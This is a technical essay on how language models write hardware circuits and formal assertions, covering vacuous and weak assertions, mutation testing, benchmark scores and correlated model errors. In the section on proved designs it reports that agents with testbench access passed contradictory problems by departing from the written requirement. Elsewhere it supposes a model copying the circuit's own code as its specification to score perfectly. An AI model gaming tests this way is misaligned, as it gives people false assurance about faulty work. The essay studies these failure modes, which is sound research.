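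Whether an assertion is vacuous depends on the circuit. `count == 3 && !clear |=> count == 3` is a useful check that a full counter holds its value until it is cleared. But a broken counter that ignores events and stays at 0 also satisfies the assertion, because it never becomes full. To detect this, a tool can check whether the precondition, `count == 3 && !clear`, is reachable. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with an efficient detection method from 2001 and notes that commercial model checkers now run such checks as standard. These checks wouldn't flag `count <= 3`, which has no precondition.

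A wrong assumption can let a faulty circuit pass even when every assertion is right. Suppose a model interprets the request for the counter as a sequence (count to three, hold, then clear) and adds the assumption that clear arrives only when the count is 3. Under this assumption, the circuit that puts the event condition before the clear condition satisfies `clear |=> count == 0`, since it returns to zero from 3. In use, clear may arrive together with an event when the count is 1, and the count then goes up to 2. A vacuity check doesn't catch the problem because clear can still occur under the assumption.

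In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and exclude every input. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives a mathematical example, a machine-written formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The statement passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language, even though two of its hypotheses contradicted each other. The project now also replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

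For misreading, Shih, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FLAG*, give a rule from a bus protocol: "DATA must remain stable when VALID is asserted and READY is LOW." The sender raises VALID when it offers a word, and the receiver raises READY when it can take it. Until then, the sender has to keep the word unchanged. SystemVerilog has an operator called `$stable`, and the obvious translation uses it directly:

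```
wrong:  (VALID && !READY) |-> $stable(DATA)
right:  (VALID && !READY) |-> ##1 $stable(DATA)
```

`$stable(DATA)` compares the current value of `DATA` with its value one tick earlier. The rule is about the next tick, so `##1` is needed to delay the comparison by one tick. Shih and colleagues note that models in earlier work made this kind of timing mistake.

They also tested AssertLLM, a system in which several language models extract information from a design document and turn it into assertions. The document described Q-Channel, a simple interface for saving power, and listed its rules clearly. AssertLLM produced 16 assertions with OpenAI's o1 model, and the researchers fixed minor syntax errors by hand. Eight of the assertions were tautologies, two were incorrect and six were correct. Together they covered five of the 13 rules. Newer models would probably do better, but the example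 shows that a specification with many assertions can still omit most of the requirements.

### False alarms and false assurance

An assertion is too strong if it forbids acceptable behaviour and too weak if it allows unacceptable behaviour. The wrong translation of the bus rule is both, as two short runs show:

| Tick | VALID | READY | DATA from a correct sender | DATA from a faulty sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
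| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The correct sender offers 7 at tick 1 and keeps it until the receiver takes it at tick 2. The wrong assertion reports a violation because DATA changed between tick 0 and tick 1. The faulty sender swaps 7 for 9 at tick 2, just as the receiver takes the word. The wrong assertion misses the swap because DATA is the same at tick 1 as at tick 0, and the assertion no longer applies at tick 2, when READY is high. A sender that always prepared its word one tick early and changed it only when READY rose would pass a full proof.

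People are likely to notice a false alarm because the tool produces a counterexample that somebody has to explain. With a false assurance, the tool reports only "proven", even though the specification allows unintended behaviour.

In another example from Kang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o wrote a weak assertion that looks natural. The request said that an arbiter's three status signals, for busy, hold and continued grant, should never be high at the same time. GPT-4o wrote `!(busy && hold && cont_gnt)`, which forbids only all three being high at once, whereas the expert's assertion allowed at most one to be high. GPT-4o's version therefore accepts seven of the eight possible combinations, and the expert's accepts four. The English wording arguably permits either reading.

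Some common scores give credit for weak assertions. Kang and colleagues used a formal tool to compare answers to 79 requests with the expert-written assertions the requests were based on. Of GPT-4o's answers, 91.1% were syntactically valid and 45.6% were fully equivalent to the expert's assertion. A relaxed score of 58.2% also counted answers that implied the expert's assertion or followed from it. A tautology follows from any assertion, so it earns this partial credit whatever the request was, as the queue assertion above did. These results are from 2024, but *FVRuleLearner* (2026) reported a similar pattern for a baseline on the same kind of task: 93.3% valid syntax, 53.3% full equivalence and 66.7% on the relaxed score.

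Another part of the benchmark has no expert answers and counts an assertion as correct if the tool can prove that it holds for the given circuit. One assertion that passed, for a machine with four states, required that state 2 be followed by state 0, 1 or 3. This rules out staying in state 2 but doesn't specify when each of the other states should follow, which is most of what the circuit does.

*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) also measures success by the share of assertions proved. Its agent raised that share from 43.2% to 82.0%, partly by revising failed assertions using the tool's feedback. Some revisions change the conditions to match the circuit's observed behaviour, which may correct a wrong assertion but removes the evidence of a fault if the circuit is wrong. The agent also runs a vacuity check to catch assertions that hold only because their conditions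 never occur, but replacing a failed assertion with a weaker one that isn't vacuous would still raise the share proved.

It can also be unclear whether a false alarm is really false. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write assertions for four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 86 failed on the unmodified design, so the researchers classed them as false positives. In one block, most of these set a limit on a waiting time that the circuit did not meet. In another, a pattern generator, all 31 came from one passage in the documentation stating that disabling a channel returns its outputs to their inactive levels. The circuit instead finishes the pattern first. Whether those 31 assertions are wrong depends on whether the designers intended what they documented or what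 they built.

### Four faulty counters

A team can look for assertions that are too weak by putting deliberate faults into copies of the circuit and checking whether any assertion fails. This method is called mutation testing, and *GateTruth* (2026) traces it to a proposal by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward for testing software. Each faulty copy is a mutant. An assertion kills a mutant if it holds for the original circuit but fails for the mutant. A mutant survives if it satisfies every assertion.

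Take four mutants of the event counter. One wraps from three back to zero, one ignores events, one ignores clear, and one counts an event that arrives during a clear, so that the count becomes 1 instead of 0. Here are five assertions to try on them, with reset held low after the start:

```
A:  count <= 3
B:  clear && !event_in |=> count == 0
C:  count == 3 && !clear |=> count == 3
D:  event_in && !clear && count != 3 |=> count == $past(count) + 1
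E:  clear && event_in |=> count == 0
```

In D, `$past(count)` is the count one tick earlier. All five hold for the intended counter. Their effects on the mutants are:

| Assertion | Wraps at three | Ignores events | Ignores clear | Counts an event during clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: count never exceeds three | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| B: clear without an event gives zero | survives | survives | killed | survives |
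| C: a full counter holds | killed | survives | survives | survives |
| D: an event adds one | survives | killed | survives | survives |
| E: clear with an event gives zero | survives | survives | killed | killed |

Assertion A is trivial and kills no mutants. B kills one. C kills the counter that wraps. The counter that ignores events passes C vacuously, and only D kills it. Someone could have written all the assertions so far from the request alone.

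Unlike the others, the last mutant may be the correct circuit. A specification that requires 0 when clear and event arrive together, as E does, kills it. But the request leaves that case open, and the model in the previous section that avoided losing events would write `clear && event_in |=> count == 1`, which the original circuit violates and the mutant satisfies. If the people who want the counter need every event counted, the mutant is right and the original is faulty. A mutation tool can report that the specification doesn't distinguish the two circuits, but somebody who knows what the counter is for has to decide which one is correct.

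The five assertions together catch all four mutants, but the specification is still incomplete. None of the assertions covers a tick with neither an event nor a clear while the count is 0, 1 or 2. A circuit that ignores the event input and counts clock ticks up to three, unless cleared, would satisfy all five. None of the mutants changes what happens on an idle tick, so the perfect score does not reveal the omission. The missing assertion is `!event_in && !clear |=> $stable(count)`, in which `|=>` supplies the delay that the bus rule needed. Adding it determines the result in all 16 cases of the original table.

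Some mutants can't be killed because they behave the same as the original circuit. For example, changing `count != 2'd3` to `count < 2'd3` alters the Verilog but not the behaviour, because a two-bit count other than 3 is always less than 3. Careful studies use an equivalence checker to remove these mutants before computing the bug kill ratio, which is the number of mutants killed divided by the number of valid mutants that behave differently from the original.

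### Coverage measures and kill ratios

Studies of generated assertions also report coverage, which can be measured without mutants. Cone-of-influence (COI) coverage measures how much of the circuit could affect the signals in the assertions. Proof coverage measures how much of that logic the solver needed for the proofs. For `count <= 3`, COI coverage is complete, because the cone of influence contains both registers, both inputs and all the logic between them. Proof coverage and the kill ratio are both zero, because any two-bit number satisfies the assertion.

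The same pattern appears in larger circuits. *AssertGen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links requirements in a document to the relevant RTL signals before writing assertions. For a large circuit that processes heart signals, its assertions reached 99.73% COI coverage but 23.55% proof coverage, and detected 8.12% of the inserted faults.

The most extensive of these evaluations is a benchmark that Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, published in May 2026. It has 83 open-source designs, among them processors, memory controllers and encryption circuits. Each comes with a specification in ordinary language, a reference circuit assumed to be correct, and 20 variants with one fault each. In the main test, a model sees only the written specification. The evaluation then proceeds in four steps:

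1. A formal tool checks the syntax of the assertions.
2. It tries to prove the valid ones on the reference circuit.
3. It measures the coverage of those it has proved.
4. It runs the proved assertions on the 20 faulty variants. A variant counts as killed if at least one assertion fails.

Wu and colleagues ran six models three times on each design. The table gives averages for a single run, and the last column shows the kill ratio when they merged the assertions from all three runs:

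| Model | Valid syntax | Proved / valid assertions | COI coverage | Proof coverage | Kill ratio | Kill ratio, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 / 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 / 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 / 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 13 / 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
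| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 77.9% | 8 / 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.2% | 5 / 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's output was valid, and the tool proved almost three-quarters of its assertions, but those assertions caught only about two of the 20 faults in an average design. A team that had proved all 22 assertions of a faulty circuit would usually have missed the fault.

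Merging three runs nearly doubled the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 18.5%, the highest in the table. (The paper's text puts this peak in the high twenties, which doesn't match the table.) The gain suggests that omission is a large part of the problem, because separate runs covered different requirements. The scores may somewhat understate the models' ability, because an assertion didn't count if the tool could neither prove nor refute it in the time allowed, even if it was correct and would have caught a fault.

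Newer models have since replaced those in the table. The November 2026 study by Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues used one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, on different and harder faults. The researchers inserted 564 bugs into the four OpenTitan blocks and kept those that the blocks' existing simulation tests missed. Removing bugs that did not change the circuit's behavior, that the tests never exercised, or that caused technical problems left 68. An assertion counted as catching a bug only if it failed on the faulty circuit, the tool proved it on the original, and its precondition was reachable in the original.

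Assertions written from the specification, with only the names and types of signals from the RTL, caught 11 of the 68 bugs, or 16%. The full system caught 41. In that system, one instance of the model first read recordings of the passing simulations, looked for behaviour that contradicted the documentation, and reported it to the instance that wrote the assertions. The 41 don't measure how complete a specification is, because the full system wrote new assertions for each faulty circuit after seeing what that circuit did. The 11 came from one set of assertions per block, written without knowledge of the bugs, so they better indicate what a team can expect if it wants a specification before it has a circuit. Some of the 27 bugs that the full system missed may violate no documented requirement, in which case no faithful specification could catch them.

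Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same method. *AssertCoder* (Tian, Ci and colleagues, 2025) reports that AssertLLM's assertions detected 79.8% of the mutants of an I²C controller, a circuit for a common two-wire bus. Lyu, Wang and colleagues report less than 2% for the same method on what appears to be the same open-source controller. The two teams used different mutants, different formal tools and their own runs of AssertLLM, so a kill ratio means very little without a description of the mutants.

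### Returning surviving mutants to the model

A surviving mutant is more useful to a model than a low score because it gives a concrete example of what the specification misses. AssertCoder, built by Tian and colleagues, writes assertions from the text, tables and diagrams of a design document, deletes those that detect no mutants, and gives the model details of the surviving mutants so that it can write more assertions. With GPT-4o, it detected an average of 85.6% of mutants on three designs, compared with 38.1% when GPT-4o was asked for assertions directly. Detection fell on all three designs when the researchers removed the feedback.

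In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) use mutants to decide whether to accept a set of assertions. GPT-5.4 writes the first set of assertions and assumptions from the specification and the RTL. Their program then makes 20 mutants, checks each one with open-source formal tools, and discards those that are no longer meaningful hardware. If the assertions kill less than 85% of the rest, the program sends the surviving mutants to the model, which strengthens the assertions for another round.

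| Design | Best kill rate | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Small processor | 100% | 1 |
| SHA-3 hash circuit | 100% | 1 |
| Serial receiver | 90.0% | 1 |
| Complete serial interface | 90.0% | 1 |
| Fourier transform | 93.8% | 2 |
| Video controller | 90.0% | 2 |
| SDRAM memory controller | 36.8% | 4 |

Six of the seven designs reached at least 90%. Four of them did so in the first round, before the model had received any surviving mutants, so the loop tested their assertions but didn't improve them. With 20 mutants, 90% also means that just two survived. The final scores are therefore weaker evidence that feedback strengthens assertions than they appear, although the video controller and the Fourier transform did improve.

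The surviving mutants were often harmless changes that no assertion could or should catch. In both serial designs, they differed from the original only in simulated delays, which formal tools ignore. The one survivor in the Fourier transform changed source text that the compiler skips.

The memory controller is a harder case. Many of its mutants changed timing settings with no visible effect in proofs covering up to 500 cycles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat these mutants as equivalent to the original circuit for practical purposes and point out that a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak assertions. But the changes may have an effect later, like the 32-bit counter that wraps after four billion events, and an incorrect timing setting can corrupt data in a real memory. In such a case, the surviving mutant is evidence of a gap in the verification, whether the cause is the assertions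 or the depth of the search.

The loop also creates an incentive to write assertions that detect any change in behaviour, whether or not it matters. If a model adds `count == 1` after a simultaneous event and clear, the tool will reject the assertion because it fails on the original counter. But the tool will accept a requirement that the original happens to meet, even if the people involved don't care about it, and the kill rate may rise. The specification then forbids other acceptable designs, which does no harm to the present circuit but will cause false alarms when somebody optimises it.

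### Sensitivity to faults in a design assumed correct

A mutation score depends on the choice of faults. Wu and colleagues made each mutant with one small edit, such as a changed constant, a swapped connection or a missing branch. They chose signals that the written specification mentions, which makes the test fairer. But a designer who misunderstands a protocol may produce a circuit that differs from the correct one in dozens of places, unlike any single-edit mutant. Zheng and colleagues warn that easy or artificial mutants can inflate a score, and that realistic ones are hard to generate in large numbers.

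The score also depends on the original circuit. A model could copy the counter's next-state rules out of the Verilog and present them as its specification. The tool would prove this specification, which would also kill every mutant that behaves differently and get a perfect score. This would happen even if the Verilog was wrong, because the copy would contain the same mistakes. Methods that learn assertions from a circuit's own behaviour come close to doing this. *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) collects varied runs of a circuit, derives assertions from them and reports about twice the mutation coverage of traditional methods. These assertions are useful for catching later changes to a circuit that people already trust, but for a new circuit they mostly describe what it does.

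In benchmarks, the reference circuit comes from an existing project, so there is some reason to think it is correct. A team with a newly generated circuit has to make its mutants from that circuit. Suppose it is the wrong counter from the previous section, which matches a specification that counts an event during a clear. The specification can kill mutants that wrap, ignore events or ignore clear, but it can also kill one that returns to 0 when clear and event coincide. That last mutant is the counter the team was supposed to build. More mutants wouldn't correct the mistake, because the specification already distinguishes the two circuits but accepts the wrong one.

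## What agreement and disagreement between circuit, specification and reference show

A counterexample shows that a circuit and its specification conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a model writes an event counter in which clear takes priority, as intended, but the specification counts an event on the clearing tick. A model checker can refute the circuit with a one-tick trace in which event and clear are both high and the count stays at 0, where the specification requires 1. The specification is wrong in this case. If the people who want the counter needed every event counted, the model checker would return the same trace, but the circuit would be wrong.

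The circuit and the specification can also conflict because of an assumption, the harness or testbench that connects them, or a written requirement that contradicts itself. Engineers usually avoid having to work out which is wrong by agreeing in advance which one to trust. A circuit that has worked for years deserves that trust. When both are new, someone has to go back to the written requirement, or to the people it came from, each time a check fails.

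### Proved designs that fail the official test

Benchmarks for circuit generation treat the official testbench as the side to believe. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, had reason to question this, because some of their designs came with proofs and failed anyway. Their framework builds a circuit in small steps. One of their examples has two registers, a and b, and computes the greatest common divisor of the numbers they start with:

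1. A language model translates the written requirement into a contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. In the example, the contract requires the greatest common divisor of a and b to stay the same at every tick. Programs check the contract for contradictions and for outputs that it leaves unconstrained, and an engineer may review it.
2. An engine turns the contract into code by applying fixed rules. When a rule needs a design decision, the engine asks the model. Here the model proposes three cases (a larger, b larger, both equal) and, for the first, replacing a with a − b.
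3. Dafny has to prove each proposal sound before the engine applies it. It proves that the three cases cover every possibility and that the subtraction preserves the greatest common divisor. If a proof fails, the model proposes something else.
4. When the engine has replaced the whole contract with code, a rule-based translator writes the RTL.

The finished code therefore satisfies its contract. Li, Mandell and Pan acknowledge that engineers still have to confirm that the contract captures the requirement.

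They tested the framework on 236 problems from three benchmarks and also audited the problems. In 26 of them, a defect in the benchmark affected the verdict: 4 of 156 in VerilogEval, 8 of 50 in RTLLM and 14 of 30 in the part of ChipBench they used. Nine problems are contradictory because the prompt specifies one behaviour and the testbench checks for another. Nine are unreliable because the testbench is faulty and may reject even the benchmark's own reference design. In the remaining eight, which are ambiguous, the prompt leaves some behaviour open or describes it inconsistently, but the testbench accepts only one interpretation.

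The table gives the number of problems passed with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. MAGE is a multi-agent system that writes its own testbenches, and ACE-RTL is the NVIDIA agent from the first section.

| Method | Could use the official testbench | Sound (210) | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model call | No | 200 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| MAGE | No | 202 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
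| Stepwise refinement | No | 201 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| MAGE | Yes | 210 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| ACE-RTL | Yes | 210 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Stepwise refinement, amended prompts | Indirectly | 204 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

None of the proved designs passed a contradictory problem. If the contract followed the prompt, the design had to fail, and the failure counts in its favour. But a single model call without a proof also failed eight of the nine, so following the prompt was enough to fail these tests. The proof mainly helps to find the cause of a failure, because it rules out a conflict between the code and the contract. The remaining possible causes are the contract, the translation into RTL and the testbench.

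The agents that could use the official testbench passed eight of the nine problems in which it contradicted the prompt. They could raise their scores this way only by producing circuits that departed from the written requirement. The stepwise framework did the same once the researchers had added the testbench's expectations to the prompts.

Li, Mandell and Pan have some interest in blaming the tests, but they list the defective problems by number or name, so others can check them. Their own designs also failed nine of the 210 sound problems. They attribute two failures to storage elements that the framework doesn't support. They don't say how many of the other seven designs were never proved, or how many, if any, had a correct proof of the wrong circuit because the contract didn't match the prompt.

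Other researchers have found faults in the same benchmarks. Huang, Kao and colleagues noticed that VerilogEval's testbenches rejected some circuits that looked correct on inspection (*Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation*, 2026). In those testbenches, one block changes the inputs at a clock edge and another compares the outputs at the same edge. Verilog does not fix which block runs first, so the checker can use a reference output that hasn't been updated for the new inputs. Adding a tiny delay before the inputs change removes the problem. Li, Mandell and Pan don't list any VerilogEval problem as unreliable, perhaps because they used a different simulator, which can run the blocks in a different order.

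### Circuits that contradict their documentation

In the OpenTitan experiment from the previous section, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues could settle every mismatch by checking the assertion against the original circuit. Of the 167 assertions, 86 were false positives, 71 exposed an inserted bug and held on the original, and the other 10 were vacuous, undetermined or true of both versions.

The researchers found that 67 of the 86 false positives, those in three of the four blocks, faithfully encode documented requirements that the RTL does not implement, rather than requirements the model invented.

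The researchers also asked the model to compare simulation traces of the unmodified blocks with the documentation. It reported nine anomalies, all of which were real contradictions. For example, the documentation of the pulse-width modulator describes an output register that delays the signal by one cycle, but the RTL drives the output directly. According to the documentation, the random number generator sends an acknowledgement after all the requested data have been consumed, but the RTL sends it as soon as the data exist, before any software has read them. Someone writing a driver from the documentation might care about that difference, even if the hardware team is happy with the circuit.

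The experiment resolved these conflicts by treating the original RTL as correct. A real project has no fault-free original, so Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues propose sending each failing assertion to an engineer with its counterexample. Based on their figures, more than half of the failures the engineer reviews could be due to problems in the documentation or the assertion rather than a bug in the circuit.

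Existing contradictions between the documentation and the circuit can also hide new bugs. When given the traces, the model missed 13 of the 68 inserted bugs, and each time its report focused on a contradiction already in the original. A team that wants to use disagreement as a warning therefore has good reason to correct its documentation first, although this means deciding for each contradiction whether the text or the circuit is right.

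### How ARM tested its own specification

ARM made such decisions over several years for its processor architecture, the rules that every ARM processor must follow. The definition had in effect been spread across a reference manual, a trusted simulator and a test suite. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate an executable specification from the same material as the manual. According to slides from ARM Research (2016), the specification was 43,000 lines long for the v8-A architecture and 15,000 for the smaller v8-M.

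The team compared the new specification with the company's other descriptions of the architecture and found bugs in all of them. Reid calls testing specifications "very much a two-way street". The older descriptions were mature and people relied on them, but the team didn't assume that a mismatch meant the new specification was wrong. The team could also resolve mismatches, because ARM defines the architecture and employs the people who can decide what it should be.

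When everyone relies on a single specification, a mistake in it can reach every product and tool derived from it. In *Who guards the guards* (2017), Reid addresses this risk with a second specification of v8-M, written at a higher level so that processor designers who aren't experts in formal verification can review it. Tools automatically check the two specifications against each other. This method found twelve bugs, two of them security bugs, in a specification that ARM had already tested extensively, and ARM fixed them all.

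Reid wanted to avoid common-mode failures, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. The second specification had a different form and different reviewers, so it was less likely to repeat a mistake in the first. A model that writes a circuit and its specification in one session has neither advantage.

### References written by a model

Many systems ask a language model to write a reference instead of relying on a trusted one. Huang and colleagues call this a silver reference, as opposed to a golden one. It implements the same written requirement as the circuit, often in Python or C++, and stands in for an authoritative circuit. They point out that when one model produces both the circuit and the silver reference, an error in either may cause a mismatch.

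*AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a Python model of the circuit and a set of tests, then revises the Verilog until it agrees with the Python. There was reason to assume that the Verilog was wrong when the two disagreed, because language models of that generation were much better at Python. On VerilogEval's hand-written problems, GPT-4 got 96% of the Python models right but only 44% of its first attempts in Verilog. If those errors were independent and exactly one of the two texts was wrong, it would be the Verilog about 97% of the time.

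That argument has since become much weaker. In the stepwise-refinement study, Gemini 4 Argon wrote Verilog that passed 147 of 152 sound VerilogEval problems in a single call. If it writes Python models about equally well, a mismatch on such a problem is about as likely to come from an error in the Python model as from one in the Verilog.

AutoVeriFix also shows how often designs that agreed with a silver reference were still wrong. On every benchmark, fewer than 9% of the accepted designs were wrong with GPT-4, and fewer than 12% with GPT-3.5. Before the system used coverage measurements to improve its tests, the figures were 22–29% and about 30%. These models are old, so the rates reveal little about current ones, but part of the cause remains. On RTLLM v2.0, 7.6% of the accepted designs were wrong, and so were 6% of the Python models. The loop revises the Verilog until it matches the Python,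 so a wrong Python model tends to produce a wrong circuit that passes. More tests wouldn't help in those cases, and neither would better coverage of the Python code, because a requirement missing from the Python model has no lines to cover.

Huang and colleagues measured false passes with a newer open model, GPT-OSS-120B. They used it to make about ten correct and ten incorrect variants of each VerilogEval reference, 3,046 circuits in all. They also used it to write testbenches in the style of an earlier system that relies on silver references. Those testbenches accepted 193 circuits that a testbench with the trusted reference rejected, roughly one in eight of the faulty circuits.

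A correct circuit can also fail checks because the reference is wrong. *VHDLSuite* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to translate Verilog problems and their testbenches into VHDL, another hardware language. One problem was a 64-bit Johnson counter, a shift register that feeds the opposite of its last bit back into the first. It starts with all 0s and fills with 1s, so after 20 clock ticks the top 20 bits should be 1. The translated circuit did this correctly from the first round, but failed four of its 136 checks.

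The model had written a wrong expected constant into the testbench, which also sampled the output at the wrong clock edge. The pipeline needed four rounds to correct both errors, and the circuit's logic never changed. With a smaller limit on repairs, the pipeline would have discarded the problem as impossible to translate. A system that always revised the circuit might have changed a correct counter to match the wrong constant. Shen and colleagues could tell that the testbench was wrong because the value after 20 ticks is easy to work out by hand. They note that a complex controller may have no such simple independent check.

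In the same project, eight of the 206 translated problems went unsolved by all seven models, each with five attempts per problem. The researchers inspected these problems and found that translation had damaged the prompts. Some had lost the information in a diagram or a timing chart, and others described the inputs or control signals incorrectly. Failure by every model is therefore a reason to check the problem for errors.

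### How much agreement adds

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement because it comes with no trace to examine. Sometimes it only means the check compared too little. The testbench for OpenTitan's pulse-width modulator, for instance, compares a pulse only if its period matches the prediction and silently skips the others, so a circuit with the wrong period can pass every test. A formal proof avoids this problem if the specification covers the period, but the circuit and the specification may still reflect the same misreading of what was intended.

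A short calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose that a request has two possible readings, like the request for the event counter, and that a model picks the wrong one 10% of the time when it writes a circuit and 10% of the time when it writes a specification. Suppose also that each text implements its reading perfectly. The proof then succeeds whenever the two readings agree:

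| Relation between the errors | Both right | Both wrong | Proof fails | Wrong circuits among those proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| A wrong circuit has a matching wrong specification 60% of the time | 86% | 6% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Always the same reading | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Before the proof, the circuit has a 10% chance of being wrong. A successful proof reduces that to about 1% if the errors are independent, and leaves it at 10% if the model always reads the request the same way. In the second case, the proof still rules out coding mistakes, which this calculation ignores, but it gives no evidence about which reading people wanted.

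Nearly one proof in five fails when the errors are independent, prompting someone to recheck the request, but every proof succeeds when the readings are identical. Judging tools by how many circuits they prove would therefore favor identical readings, even though that arrangement catches no misreadings.

### Programs that people wrote independently

Engineers had the same problem with human programmers long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote of their outputs. If failures are independent and rare, the chance that most versions fail together falls rapidly as the number of versions grows.

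Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats it. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote, without communicating, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on one million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

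Eckhardt and Lee had a theoretical explanation that doesn't require the programmers to copy each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written versions both fail is

```
E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var[θ(x)]
```

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that half of all versions fail on it, and that no version fails on the other 99. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Independence predicts that two versions fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they do so on 0.25%, 100 times as often. An ambiguous sentence in the requirement has the same effect as a hard input, because everyone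 has to interpret it and many will choose the same interpretation.

Later debate was mostly about the practical consequences. Littlewood and Miller argued that deliberately varying the development method could make versions more reliable together. Their extension of the formula replaces the variance with the covariance between the difficulties under two methods, which can be small or even negative if one method makes the other's hard cases easy. Hatton concluded that several versions can be worth having even when their failures aren't independent.

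Both conclusions also apply to a circuit and its specification. The one difference is that a vote needs at least three versions, whereas a proof compares two texts and fails if they conflict. A second text is therefore useful if it exposes some of the errors in the first, but multiplying the two error rates does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that the circuit is wrong.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

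A common suggestion is to restore independence by having different models write the circuit and the specification, or by using different languages or prompts. Ron and colleagues tested much of this when they repeated the 1986 experiment. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

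The programs were good, and 27 of them never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most failures came from the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, it can be far larger than necessary. The requirement was clear enough, but models from several companies still made this mistake. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in how to compare angles near a threshold.

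Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that using several versions helps, and it is for programs with unusual faults. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the group's members share, as the remaining 419 failures show.

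Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, separated the effects of model, language and prompt. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. The researchers then calculated how much of the benefit that independent failures would have brought a majority vote actually achieved:

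| What the three versions had in common | Share of the possible gain, same | Share of the possible gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Varying the model helped most, varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all. Even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and five versions did no better than three. The least correlated pair of models reached 59%, so it matters which models are combined. But no combination was more reliable than the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, used alone.

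Different failures can also have the same cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, and most came from the same misguided shortcut. Failures also coincided more strongly on edge cases, which are the very inputs a second opinion ought to cover.

The researchers call these contest problems a best case for independence because the requirements were precise and allowed only one correct behaviour. Requests for circuits are often less precise, which adds a shared source of error that this experiment largely excluded. However, the experiment did not include the largest models, and newer ones may fail differently.

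Tests outside programming also find that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found that models which answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

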